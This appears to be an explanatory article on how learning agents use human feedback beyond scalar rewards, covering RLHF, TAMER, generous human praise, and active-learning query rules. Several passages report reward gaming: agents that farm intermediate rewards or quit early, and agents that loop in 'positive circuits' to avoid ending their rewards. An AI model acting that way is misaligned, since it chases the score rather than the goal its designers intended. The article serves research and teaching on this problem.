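# Feedback channels between people and learning agents beyond scalar rewards

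## What a reward number tells a learner, and what a question can add

Many machine learning systems learn to act from a reward, a number that scores how good their behaviour was. The method suits games, which already keep score, and is now also used for robots and the language models behind chatbots. People seldom teach each other with numbers. A driving instructor might grab the wheel, demonstrate a turn, say that the second attempt at parking was better than the first, or explain why the mirror matters. Researchers have built systems that can learn from messages like these. Each kind of message is a feedback channel, and the person who sends the messages is the teacher. In much of this work, the system also asks the teacher questions, chosen so that the answers will be worth the teacher's time.

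### Agents, rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, the learner is an agent, a program that acts, observes what happens and adjusts. At each step it observes its situation, called the state, and picks an action, which leads to the next state. For a robot laying a table, the state might be the positions of the cutlery and the robot's arm, and an action might be a small movement of the gripper. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, now usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability.

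A scalar reward is a single number for how good a state, an action or a whole behaviour was, and training pushes the policy towards behaviour that collects more of it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the total for a trajectory τ of H steps, its return, as

R(τ) = Σ γʰ R(sₕ, aₕ), summed over steps h = 0 to H − 1,

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many tasks pay nothing until the end. The agent then has to work out which of its hundreds of actions earned the final number, a difficulty that goes by the name of credit assignment.

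In a game, the score can serve as the reward. For most other tasks, an engineer writes a formula, and small flaws in it can produce strange behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that collect intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. A person could instead give the rewards directly, but this takes a lot of effort because the agent needs at least one reward per episode (one full run at the task). Waiting for the person also slows the agent down, and people find it hard to assign numbers to single actions consistently.

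Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets round this by learning a reward model, a function that predicts how good a person would judge a behaviour to be. Usually, the person watches pairs of short trajectories and picks the better one, and the system fits the reward model to these choices. The agent then trains on the model's scores by ordinary reinforcement learning, the person judges its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. With a language model, the reward model scores a finished reply, and training combines that score with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains.

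In the best-known early demonstration, from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons made by a person. The person spent less than an hour on them, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours in simulation. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a much clumsier backflip.

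The agent in this arrangement still learns from a scalar, but the person no longer has to give feedback as numbers. A reward model can in principle learn from any message that carries information about what the person wants.

### Counting in bits

Information theory gives a rough way to compare channels. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and a choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits. So a thumbs up or down carries at most 1 bit, and a rating from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

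Those are ceilings, and real feedback often falls well below them. If the probability of a thumbs up is p, a thumb carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which reaches 1 only when p is one half. A teacher who approves 99 times in 100 sends about 0.08 bits a time, because the learner could have guessed nearly every answer. A teacher who only ever hands out sevens and eights has turned a ten-point scale into a thumb.

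A single reward for a whole task also carries little information about which parts were wrong. Suppose the table-laying robot places ten objects, each independently as likely to be wrong as right. That makes 1,024 possible patterns of error, and a thumbs down for the whole table rules out only the pattern with no errors. The robot cannot tell whether the fork was misplaced or where it should go. If the teacher is counting correct objects, a score of 6 out of 10 is more useful but still leaves 210 patterns. Asking whether the fork is in the right place would halve the 1,024 possibilities whatever the answer, and ten such questions, one per object, would identify every mistake. If the teacher moves the fork, the robot also learns where it belongs.

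The shortage of information is especially severe in language models. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of low-compute fine-tuning from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares reward-based training with supervised learning, in which the model trains on the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position. Supervised learning supplies information in proportion to the length of the text, while a reward supplies a roughly fixed amount per episode. When episodes are thousands of tokens long, a reward therefore supplies about 1,000 times less information per token. One of the company's training runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model had about 320,000 bits to absorb over the whole run.

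Such training still works. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why, for runs that can now stretch to hundreds of thousands of tokens with a single, often binary, reward at the end. The backflip suggests one reason a few bits can be enough. The person only had to convey the goal, and the robot learned through practice how to reach it. Still, the teacher might have conveyed more in that hour through better questions or a wider channel.

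### A learner that picks its own questions

Active learning is the study of learners that choose their questions, or queries. It runs as a loop:

1. The learner holds a belief, which is a set of hypotheses about what the teacher wants, often with a probability for each.
2. It picks a query.
3. The teacher answers.
4. The learner drops or marks down the hypotheses that fit the answer badly, and returns to step 2 with what is left.

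The version space is the set of hypotheses that fit every answer so far. Formulas for choosing the next question differ, but most give higher scores to questions whose answers the learner cannot yet predict.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a small example to show how much the choice of question matters. A learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Points at or above the threshold are labelled positive, and points below it negative. If labelled points arrive at random, the learner needs about 1,000 of them, because most land far from the threshold and the learner could have predicted their labels. A learner that picks its own points needs about ten. It first asks about 0.5, and if the answer is "positive", the threshold lies in the lower half, so it asks about 0.25 next. Both learners receive one-bit labels, but each label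 in the search gives a full bit of information because it halves the interval, while most random labels give far less.

A teacher who knows the threshold can do better still by picking one negative and one positive example, 0.001 apart, on either side of it. Two examples are enough at any precision. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) notes that an active learner still has to explore the boundary, whereas a teacher can guide the learner to it.

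The main reason to let the learner ask questions is that the two-example lesson requires the teacher to know in detail how the learner learns, and few people who teach a robot or a chatbot do. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a learner that has to find the slope of a line through the origin. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, one point on the line teaches it the slope exactly. If it uses ridge regression, which shrinks estimates towards zero, the same point teaches the wrong slope, and the teacher has to place the point off the line by exactly the right amount to compensate.

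Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that human teachers may fall short of the ideal, and suggest that the machine could coach them, for instance by asking for two examples close together on either side of the boundary. But an active learner can also miss things. It can detect where its hypotheses disagree, but it has no reason to ask about something the teacher cares about if none of those hypotheses includes it. This is a reason to let the teacher volunteer information too, as interactive machine learning tools do.

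### The kinds of message

Feedback that goes beyond a reward number gives the learner a different kind of information. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted the feedback in them along nine dimensions. The table uses the dimensions that best separate the main channels.

| Message | Who usually starts | What is judged | What the message does |
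|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | The learner, sometimes the teacher | One behaviour by itself | Evaluates |
| Comparison | The learner | Two or more behaviours against each other | Evaluates |
| Feature | Either | A property, such as how close a glass stands to the edge | Describes |
| Demonstration | The teacher, unless the learner requests one | Nothing the agent did; the teacher supplies a good performance | Instructs |
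| Correction | The teacher | The agent's behaviour against an improved version | Instructs |
| Language | Either | Anything from one action to the whole task | Any of the three |

The last column matters because it determines how broadly a message applies. Metz and colleagues use the example of a household robot. An owner who dislikes the way it cleaned a piece of furniture is evaluating one performance. "Use a different cleaner" is an instruction about what to do instead. A remark that wooden surfaces of this type always need a special cleaner is a description, and it also applies to tables the robot has never seen. Language has no single entry in the table because ordinary sentences can do all three. Kaufmann and colleagues, by contrast, classify natural language as description, which seems too narrow for the way people talk to machines.

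Who starts the exchange affects what the learner can infer. When the learner asks a question, its own method selects the example, but when the teacher volunteers feedback, the teacher's choice of when to give it is also evidence. For example, someone who clicks an optional thumbs down on a chatbot's reply probably feels strongly about it. Silence is harder to interpret because it may mean that the person agreed or that nobody was looking.

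The maximum number of bits varies widely from row to row. A choice between two behaviours carries at most 1 bit, while a demonstration of 20 steps, with four possible actions at each, could carry up to 40. But demonstrating takes more effort and skill, because the teacher must be able to do the task, which judging often does not require. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that judgements of observed behaviour are also the easiest kind of feedback to direct with active learning, and that developers often start a reward model on richer feedback, such as demonstrations, and refine it with judgements. Because each comparison carries so little information, a reward model can learn to reward something that merely happened to accompany the better behaviour.

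### Why alignment researchers took this up

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their users and designers intend. Alignment researchers turned to active learning and richer feedback because goals are hard to write down and human judgement is expensive. Two early statements of these problems are now mostly of historical interest, but they shaped much of the later work.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues judged in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) that writing a complete objective by hand for a general-purpose system seemed impossibly difficult. The system would have to learn the goal from examples, which can leave the goal ambiguous. They retell a parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its training photographs stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned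 to detect brightness instead. An active learner would keep both hypotheses, tank type and brightness, and look for a picture for which they predict different labels, such as an American tank on a sunny day. If a person labeled it American, the learner could rule out brightness.

Taylor and colleagues thought the methods of the time were inadequate, since most assumed either that the set of hypotheses was very simple or that future cases would resemble the training data. One stricter framework, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), has the learner classify a case only when all its remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise ask a human for a label. Efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees held only if one of the hypotheses was correct, which is a strong assumption for human values. Two years later, Leike and colleagues attributed part of the problem to users,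 who often have only an implicit understanding of what they want.

Arbital's *Efficient feedback* discusses how to reduce the amount of human feedback that training requires. It is a post by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also co-wrote the OpenAI account of the backflip. Christiano imagines training a system to answer questions. A database of human answers can be reused for many models, but scores for a system's own answers can't, because those answers differ between systems and change as a system improves. People therefore have to keep judging throughout training. Christiano's remedies include an evaluator trained to predict the human ratings, active learning to save human attention for the most informative cases, and better use of unlabelled data. He also wanted researchers to test which kinds of feedback worked most efficiently, whereas earlier work on active learning had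 usually taken the form of the query as given.

The evaluator became the reward model, now a standard part of RLHF. Experiments with the form of the query have influenced practice less. Metz and colleagues observe that pairwise comparisons are so common that many people use "RLHF" to mean only learning from preferences.

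## What people do when a reward is all they can give

An agent that learns from a person's rewards must assume something about what those rewards mean. Most algorithms assume that each reward scores what the agent has just done. From 2006 onwards, several research groups let ordinary people send rewards to agents and studied how they used them. Some people used rewards to tell the agent what to do next. Others scored the agent's behaviour as the designers intended, but so generously that an agent maximising its total reward would have learned to avoid its goal.

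### Rewarding the bowl

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had people teach a simulated robot in a kitchen to bake a cake, which meant picking up and using the ingredients in an acceptable order. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes the interface. Teachers dragged the mouse to fill a reward bar, in one direction for praise and in the other for blame, and a longer drag sent a larger number. They could also click on an object to link the reward to it. The researchers told the teachers that they could not tell the robot which action to take.

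Although they could only give rewards, some teachers used them to suggest what the robot should do next. When the robot was in a position to pick up an empty bowl, they rewarded the bowl before it had been touched. Another person would understand the suggestion, but an ordinary reinforcement learner credits the reward to whatever it did before, which might be putting down the flour.

Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the interface and the algorithm so that teachers could give guidance as well as rewards. In a second user study, the robot's learning improved significantly on several measures. Guidance helps because the robot has less to explore. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, report that guidance greatly reduces the number of states a learner explores, and that the reduction is larger for larger tasks.

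Some teachers also used rewards as encouragement. Adding a separate button for encouragement in a later version made them less likely to do so. In both cases, giving teachers a separate way to send other messages brought the remaining rewards closer to what the algorithm assumed.

### TAMER, an agent that predicts its teacher

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone kept the single reward channel but changed how the agent used it. They reasoned that a person who praises an action has usually considered its long-term effects already, so the agent can treat the praise as a judgement of those effects and avoid most of the credit assignment problem.

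Their method is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set it out as a loop:

1. The trainer watches the agent and presses a button for good or bad, which the program turns into a number h.
2. The agent compares h with Ĥ(s, a), its prediction of the trainer's reward for the recent action a in state s, and adjusts the prediction to reduce the error.
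3. In the next state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

The agent takes the action for which Ĥ, its model of the trainer's reward, predicts the highest immediate reward, without adding up predictions over future steps. This turns a reinforcement learning problem into supervised learning, with the trainer supplying the labels.

People take a moment to react, so the agent may have taken another action by the time they press the button. TAMER handles this by spreading each reward over the last few actions, with more weight on those the trainer was more likely to be reacting to. If no reward arrives, the agent does not update its model, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have quit, satisfied with the result. The agent needs no random exploration in simple tasks. When the trainer keeps punishing an action, that action's predicted reward eventually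 drops below that of an alternative, and the agent tries the alternative.

The first test was Tetris. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, found that their agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game. It reached that level about ten times faster than the best agents of the time that learned without a teacher.

### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

TAMER agents maximize only the next reward. Most reinforcement learning agents give much more weight to later rewards, with a discount factor γ that is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer has written the reward formula. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that nearly all earlier projects with human trainers had used lower discount factors. Thomaz and Breazeal, for example, had used 0.75. Knox and Stone suspected that this was because people are generous with rewards.

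This generosity is well documented. In the cake study, 16 of the 18 teachers gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of the session, when the robot generally performed worst. Over the whole session, about 70% of the feedback was positive. Knox and Stone added up the rewards from 46 trainers in two of their earlier experiments and found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative, while the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given more positive reward than negative.

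A small example shows the danger. Suppose an agent stands two steps from its goal, and reaching the goal ends the task. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going straight to the goal is worth

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

Stepping forward and back forever is worth

1 − 0.5(0.9) + 0.9² − 0.5(0.9³) + … = (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.9.

So an agent that maximises its discounted reward will never reach the goal. Each round trip earns it more reward than it loses, and reaching the goal would end the rewards. Knox and Stone call such a loop a "positive circuit".

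With these rewards, looping yields a higher return than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.82. The trainer could raise the reward for the last step, but it would have to exceed 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and be nearly 25 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, no finite reward is enough. The trainer could instead avoid the problem by penalizing a step back by a full point. At γ = 0.9, the loop would then be worth only about 0.5, and the agent would go to the goal.

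Knox and Stone first looked for this effect in old data from mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained new agents on reward models from 19 human trainers, using various discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, yet the agents collected more predicted reward than at γ = 0. The trainers had taught short-sighted agents, though, and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

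A second experiment addressed this objection by letting people train agents at each discount factor directly. Online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. The shortest route took 19 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose from 0 to 1. Of the 42 trainers whose data Knox and Stone kept, 35 created at least one positive circuit, including half of those who punished more than they rewarded.

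The trainers did adapt their feedback to the agent. Everyone who taught a fully short-sighted agent gave more reward than punishment, but most of those who taught agents with γ of 0.99 or more did the reverse. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. The positive bias is therefore partly a response to the learner, and some people can overcome it when they see that praise isn't working, though most of them still left a loop for the agent to exploit.

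### What short-sightedness costs

With γ = 0, the agent in the small example ignores future rewards, so it can't get caught in the loop. It compares +1 for a step forward with −0.5 for a step back, steps forward, then makes the same comparison again and reaches the goal.

A short-sighted agent creates work for the trainer. It learns which action earns approval in each situation but can't work out a route for itself, so the trainer has to show approval or disapproval all along the way, which Knox and Stone describe as micromanaging. If something blocks the usual route, what the agent has learned may be useless even though the goal hasn't moved.

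Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, found a remedy that changes the task instead of the trainer. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and continues, so finishing no longer ends its reward. In the small example, if the start is two steps from the goal, an agent that goes straight to the goal each time now earns +1 on every step. Its total discounted reward is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 2.9 for the loop.

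Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this one change. The agents now did about equally well at all discount factors below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. The researchers then tested whether the far-sighted agents had learned more than a route. They started each of 19 successful agents from the 0.99 group at ten squares off the best path, and 18 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the path, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of the 14 successful agents at γ = 0.9 did, and none of those at lower values did. The obstacle test is the better evidence, because agents in the different groups may have had different amounts of practice on the off-path squares.

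The remedy also needed a lot of computation. The program recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is easy with 30 squares but impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone tried a more practical algorithm that mostly updated squares near the agent. With it, the agent took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 with the full method. They suspected that generous praise was again the cause, because it raised the value of places the agent had already visited while unexplored squares stayed at zero. The agent therefore stayed near where it had been praised, and the trainer could not reward it for squares it never reached.

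### What teachers choose when they have a choice

All these trainers could give little besides reward. Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011), in *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student*, built an interface with more options. Teachers taught a simulated drone to find cargo boats, tell them apart from fishing boats, and take radiation readings. They could demonstrate a procedure, label objects on a map, or give feedback of one to three happy or frowning faces. A hidden person controlled the drone, so that its limits as a learner would not discourage anyone from teaching naturally.

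Among the first 12 participants, feedback was the least popular teaching method and came late, with only 7.5% of it in the first third of the session and 62.5% in the last. Demonstrations and labels were spread almost evenly across the session. The study grew to 44 people, and Amershi and colleagues report that none taught by feedback alone. In *Humans Teaching Robots*, Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011) describe a common cycle in which the teacher demonstrated something, tested the student on it and then gave feedback on the result.

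The task partly explains this. A teacher cannot use a happy face to convey that a cargo boat is one with a cargo hold, and has little to praise until the student has attempted something. The order was different in other set-ups. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback*, 58 people taught a simulated arm three reaching tasks on a limited budget and tended to give evaluative feedback earlier than demonstrations. But in *Towards Engaging Teaching Interfaces for Mobile Robots*, 20 people who taught a robot to navigate clearly preferred demonstrations. People seem to want more than one channel, but which one they use first depends on the task and on how much effort each message takes.

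In a 2007 study summarised by Amershi and colleagues, Stumpf and colleagues showed people an email classifier's predictions, with explanations of how it had reached them, and asked for feedback of any kind that might correct its mistakes. They presented everything on paper so that it would not look like a finished product and people would feel free to criticise it. Participants made about 500 comments, in which they suggested different features, said that some features should count for more or less, and changed the information the classifier extracted from the text. A label such as "wrong folder" would have conveyed none of this. A learner can also ask people about features directly.

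### The case for keeping the button

Knox and Stone's 2009 paper makes a good case for simple rewards. Sometimes a person can see that an agent did badly but can't say why, which makes advice much harder to give than a thumbs down. Demonstrations can be harder still, especially when a robot has more joints than anyone can control at once. A reward button also works for almost any task without a new interface. One of their arguments is weaker now, because they compared rewards with advice that people often had to write in a programming language, and today's language models accept ordinary sentences.

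Rewards can also convey more than a thumbs up or thumbs down. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) describes explicit feedback, often binary or scalar, as the most common way to shape an agent's behaviour, and cites earlier evidence that training is more successful with wider rating scales.

But a wider scale leaves more room for people to disagree about what the numbers mean. For *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a card game in which the player looks for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four features, such as colour and shape. Nearly everyone gave top marks for a correct answer, but people scored the same wrong answers differently. The researchers inferred from the scores that nine people gave partial credit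 only for picking cards that belonged to the solution, seven only for features that satisfied the rules, and the other 20 for both.

Each of these is a sensible way to mark a wrong answer. Georgiou and colleagues then fitted a scoring rule to each person's marks and used the rules to train models in simulation. Some rules produced significantly better models than others, and a person's familiarity with machine learning did not significantly affect how well their rule worked. A teacher can therefore be careful and consistent, and agree fully with the researchers about the goal, but still teach less effectively than someone else using the same ten numbers.

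The teacher may also be mistaken about the world. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that feedback can reflect what people believe about how an environment works as well as what they want. Someone who wrongly thinks a floor is slippery might punish a robot for crossing it quickly, and a standard reward learner could infer that this person likes slow robots. If the person could also tell the robot that the floor is slippery, the robot could check whether that was true.

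## How a learner chooses what to ask

A learner that can ask questions needs a supply of possible questions and a rule for ranking them. Researchers worked out most of the theory for label queries, which ask the teacher to judge or classify one example, but the same ideas apply to other kinds of question. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) is the standard account. In one of its examples, a program learned to tell online posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time if it had asked about the posts it was least sure of, and 73% if it had asked about random ones.

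### Where the questions come from

One early approach let the learner invent examples and ask people to label them. This gives the learner the widest choice, but people can't always answer. When Lang and Baum tried it with handwritten characters in 1992, many of the images their neural network produced were hybrids that matched no real symbol. Olsson (2009), in *A literature survey of active machine learning*, notes a similar problem with text, where a document may stop making sense after a program swaps some of its words.

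Invented examples work better when the answer comes from an experiment. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that chose yeast mutants and growth media, then tested whether the yeast thrived. Its materials cost a hundredth as much as those for random experiments and a third as much as those for always running the cheapest experiment.

In stream-based learning, real examples arrive one at a time, and the learner decides immediately whether to ask about each one. This needs little memory, so it suits small devices. Most applications use pool-based learning, in which the learner ranks a whole collection of unlabelled examples and asks about the top-ranked one.

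Language models have brought back invented examples. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which a language model writes new examples for people to label, and others in which it picks the examples or supplies the labels itself. The examples it writes are readable, but they may not resemble anything the learner will meet later. Labels from a model are cheap, but Xia and colleagues warn that a model may reinforce its own tendencies by labeling machine-written text. It also can't supply information that only a particular teacher has, such as how that person likes the table laid.

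### Searching by halves

The threshold search described earlier shows where the largest savings come from. The learner's errors can only fall in the gap between the highest example it knows to be negative and the lowest it knows to be positive. After n random labels, that gap holds roughly 1/n of all examples, so an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε labels. If each label halves the gap, the number needed is only

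k = log₂(1/ε).

Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, applies this to a pool of a million unlabelled examples, where about 20 labels are enough.

Halving also works when the hypotheses don't lie along a line. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a robot concepts made from two paper cutouts, one above the other. Each cutout had one of four colours, three shapes and two sizes, so each arrangement had six attributes. A HOUSE was a pink triangle above a square, regardless of either cutout's size or the square's colour. The robot started with the assumption that a concept required particular values for some attributes and allowed any value for the rest, but it had to learn which attributes and values were required.

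Suppose the teacher shows the robot a small pink triangle above a large green square and says that it is a house. For each attribute, either the value shown is essential or any value will do, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 hypotheses. The robot can then ask about arrangements that differ from this one in a single attribute:

| Attribute changed | Still a house? | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the top | No | 32 |
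| Shape of the top | No | 16 |
| Size of the top | Yes | 8 |
| Colour of the bottom | Yes | 4 |
| Shape of the bottom | No | 2 |
| Size of the bottom | Yes | 1 |

Singling out one of 64 hypotheses takes six bits, so no other sequence of yes-or-no questions could guarantee a faster result. If the robot instead changed all six attributes at once and the teacher said "not a house", it could rule out only the hypothesis that nothing matters. Random arrangements would also mostly get the answer "not a house", because only 16 of the 552 possible arrangements are houses.

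The teacher's first example provided about half the information. Before it, each cutout had 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible descriptions (four colours or any, three shapes or any, two sizes or any), so the pair had 3,600. The example cut these hypotheses to 64, a gain of 5.8 bits, which is almost as much as the six answers that followed provided.

In the six-question search, one wrong answer would leave the robot with a wrong concept that fitted everything it had been told. Cakmak and colleagues therefore had their robot keep the hypotheses that fitted the most labels, so that later labels could outweigh a mistake.

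### Uncertainty and disagreement

Most tasks have too many hypotheses to list, so learners score questions in other ways. The simplest is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example whose label the model predicts with the least confidence. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work on language processing, 20 of the 48 respondents who had used active learning with human annotators reported a method of this type, more than any other type.

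With two possible labels, the learner asks about the example whose probability of being positive is closest to one half. With more labels, this rule has three common versions. Let P(y | x) be the model's probability that example x has label y, and let ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ be the two most likely labels.

- Least confidence picks the example with the highest 1 − P(ŷ₁ | x).
- Margin sampling picks the one with the lowest P(ŷ₁ | x) − P(ŷ₂ | x).
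- Entropy sampling picks the one with the highest −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), summed over the labels.

These rules can disagree. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one photograph, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for another. Margin sampling picks the first photograph because its top two labels are tied, while the other two rules pick the second. Settles suggests margin sampling to reduce the number of wrong labels, and entropy when the probabilities themselves need to be accurate.

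Uncertainty sampling relies on a single model to know where it is weak. Query by committee instead trains several models on the same labels and asks about the examples on which they disagree most. One measure is vote entropy,

−Σ (V(y)/C) log (V(y)/C),

where V(y) is the number of the C models that vote for label y. A second measure averages how far each model's probabilities lie from the committee's mean, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

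The committee stands in for the version space, which is usually too large to store. Cakmak and colleagues worked on a problem small enough that they could use the whole version space as the committee. Settles reports good results with only two or three members, but the members have to differ. If they all make the same mistake, the learner will see no disagreement and won't ask. A common remedy is to train each member on a different random sample of the labelled data.

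### Estimating the effect of an answer

Other rules estimate how an answer would affect the model. Because the answer isn't available yet, the learner estimates the effect of each possible label and weights it by that label's predicted probability.

Expected model change picks the example that would alter the model most. For models that learn by gradient descent, the score is

Σ P(y | x) ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖,

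where ∇ℓ(x, y) is the gradient from training on x with label y, and the bars denote its length. The rule can overrate an example simply because one of its features has an unusually large value. A large change to the model is also not necessarily an improvement.

Expected error reduction aims directly at improvement. It picks the example with the lowest

Σ P(y | x) Σ [1 − P⁺(ŷ | u)],

where the outer sum runs over the possible labels of x and the inner one over the unlabelled examples u. P⁺ is the model's prediction after retraining on x with label y, and ŷ is the most likely label for u under that new model. The inner sum is therefore the number of mistakes the retrained model would expect to make. Settles calls this approach near-optimal, but it is usually the most expensive. With two labels and 10,000 candidates, the learner would have to retrain 20,000 times to choose one question, and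 test each new model on the rest of the pool.

Variance reduction avoids the retraining. When a model predicts a number, its expected squared error splits into three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance.

A learner's expected prediction error has three parts, which are noise, bias and variance. Noise comes from the labels, and bias comes from the limits of the model, such as fitting a straight line to a curve. Variance depends on which examples the learner saw, so it is the only part that better questions can reduce. A learner using variance reduction picks the example that would most reduce the average variance across all inputs. Statisticians estimate this from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the model's parameters. For a model with K parameters, inverting the matrix takes about K³ steps for each candidate. A model with a million parameters,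 which is tiny by current standards, would need about 10¹⁸ steps, so researchers use approximations.

Error and variance reduction both consider the whole pool, which makes them less likely to waste questions on oddities. Uncertainty sampling can pick an example that lies exactly on the model's boundary but resembles nothing else, so its label says little about other cases. Density weighting is a cheap correction:

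score(x) = φ(x) × (average similarity of x to the pool)^β.

Here φ(x) is the score from any simpler rule, and β sets how much typical examples count. In the early experiments that Settles reviews, weighting by density worked better than ignoring it. But it depends on a good measure of similarity, and it gives rare cases low scores even if mistakes there would be serious.

### Information gain and the value of an answer

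A model can be uncertain about a label because it has learned too little, or because the label is close to random. Entropy sampling treats these cases alike. Information gain separates them by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew which hypothesis was true:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | hypothesis),

where H is entropy and the average weights each hypothesis by its probability. Suppose half of the learner's hypotheses are certain that the answer is "yes" and the other half that it is "no". The answer is worth one bit. If every hypothesis predicts a coin toss, entropy sampling still gives the question a score of one bit, but its information gain is zero. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) describes the attraction to random labels as "noise-seeking" and says that it is common in active learning.

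Query by committee with the Kullback–Leibler measure estimates the same quantity if the committee is a fair sample of the learner's beliefs. For neural networks, a method called BALD estimates it by sampling different settings of the model's parameters.

Even real information may not change what the learner does. Suppose a robot can carry a glass around the left or right side of a table. The owner may want the left side, want the right side or not care, each with probability one third. The preferred side is worth 1 and the other side 0, while both are worth 0.5 to an owner who doesn't care. If the robot asks nothing, either route has an expected value of 0.5.

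The robot could ask "Do you care which side I take?" or "Do you want me to take the left side?" Each question separates one hypothesis from the other two, so each has an information gain of about 0.92 bits. But after hearing whether the owner cares, the robot still has no reason to prefer one side, and the expected value stays at 0.5. If it asks about the left side and hears "yes", it can take a route worth 1. If it hears "no", it can go right, which is worth 1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The expected value rises to

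⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.75 ≈ 0.83.

The expected value of information captures this difference. For a question with possible answers a, it is

EVOI = Σ P(a) V(a) − V₀,

where V₀ is the expected value of the best action now, and V(a) is the expected value of the best action after answer a. The question about the left side scores 0.33 and the question about caring scores 0.

The calculation can take a lot of computation, because the learner has to find its best plan for every possible answer to every question. For a robot, each plan might need its own reinforcement learning run. A learner that looks only one question ahead can also undervalue a question that becomes useful later. For example, "Do you care?" scores zero by itself, but it would be useful if the robot could follow it with "Which side?"

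The learner can also use this rule to decide when to stop asking. If it can measure the time or money a question takes on the same scale as the question's value, it should ask only while the best question is worth more than it takes. Most older methods treat every question as equally demanding, but Settles cites a report that marking every speech sound in a recording takes about 400 times as long as the recording itself. Xia and colleagues add that costs vary further when people and language models share the labelling, partly because developers pay for a model's work by the length of its input and output.

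### When the saving shrinks

Halving works because each answer reliably rules something out. If answers are noisy, the learner has to ask many similar questions near the boundary to average out the errors. Suppose the best available hypothesis has error rate ν, and the learner must come within ε of that rate. Dasgupta shows that a learner given labels for randomly chosen examples may need about dν/ε² labels, where d measures how flexible the set of hypotheses is. For some data, no active learner can use fewer than about dν²/ε². If ν is 10%, the saving on such data is at most about tenfold, however accurate the learner has to be. In the noise-free threshold search, the saving keeps growing as ε shrinks, and is about a hundredfold at ε = 0.1%.

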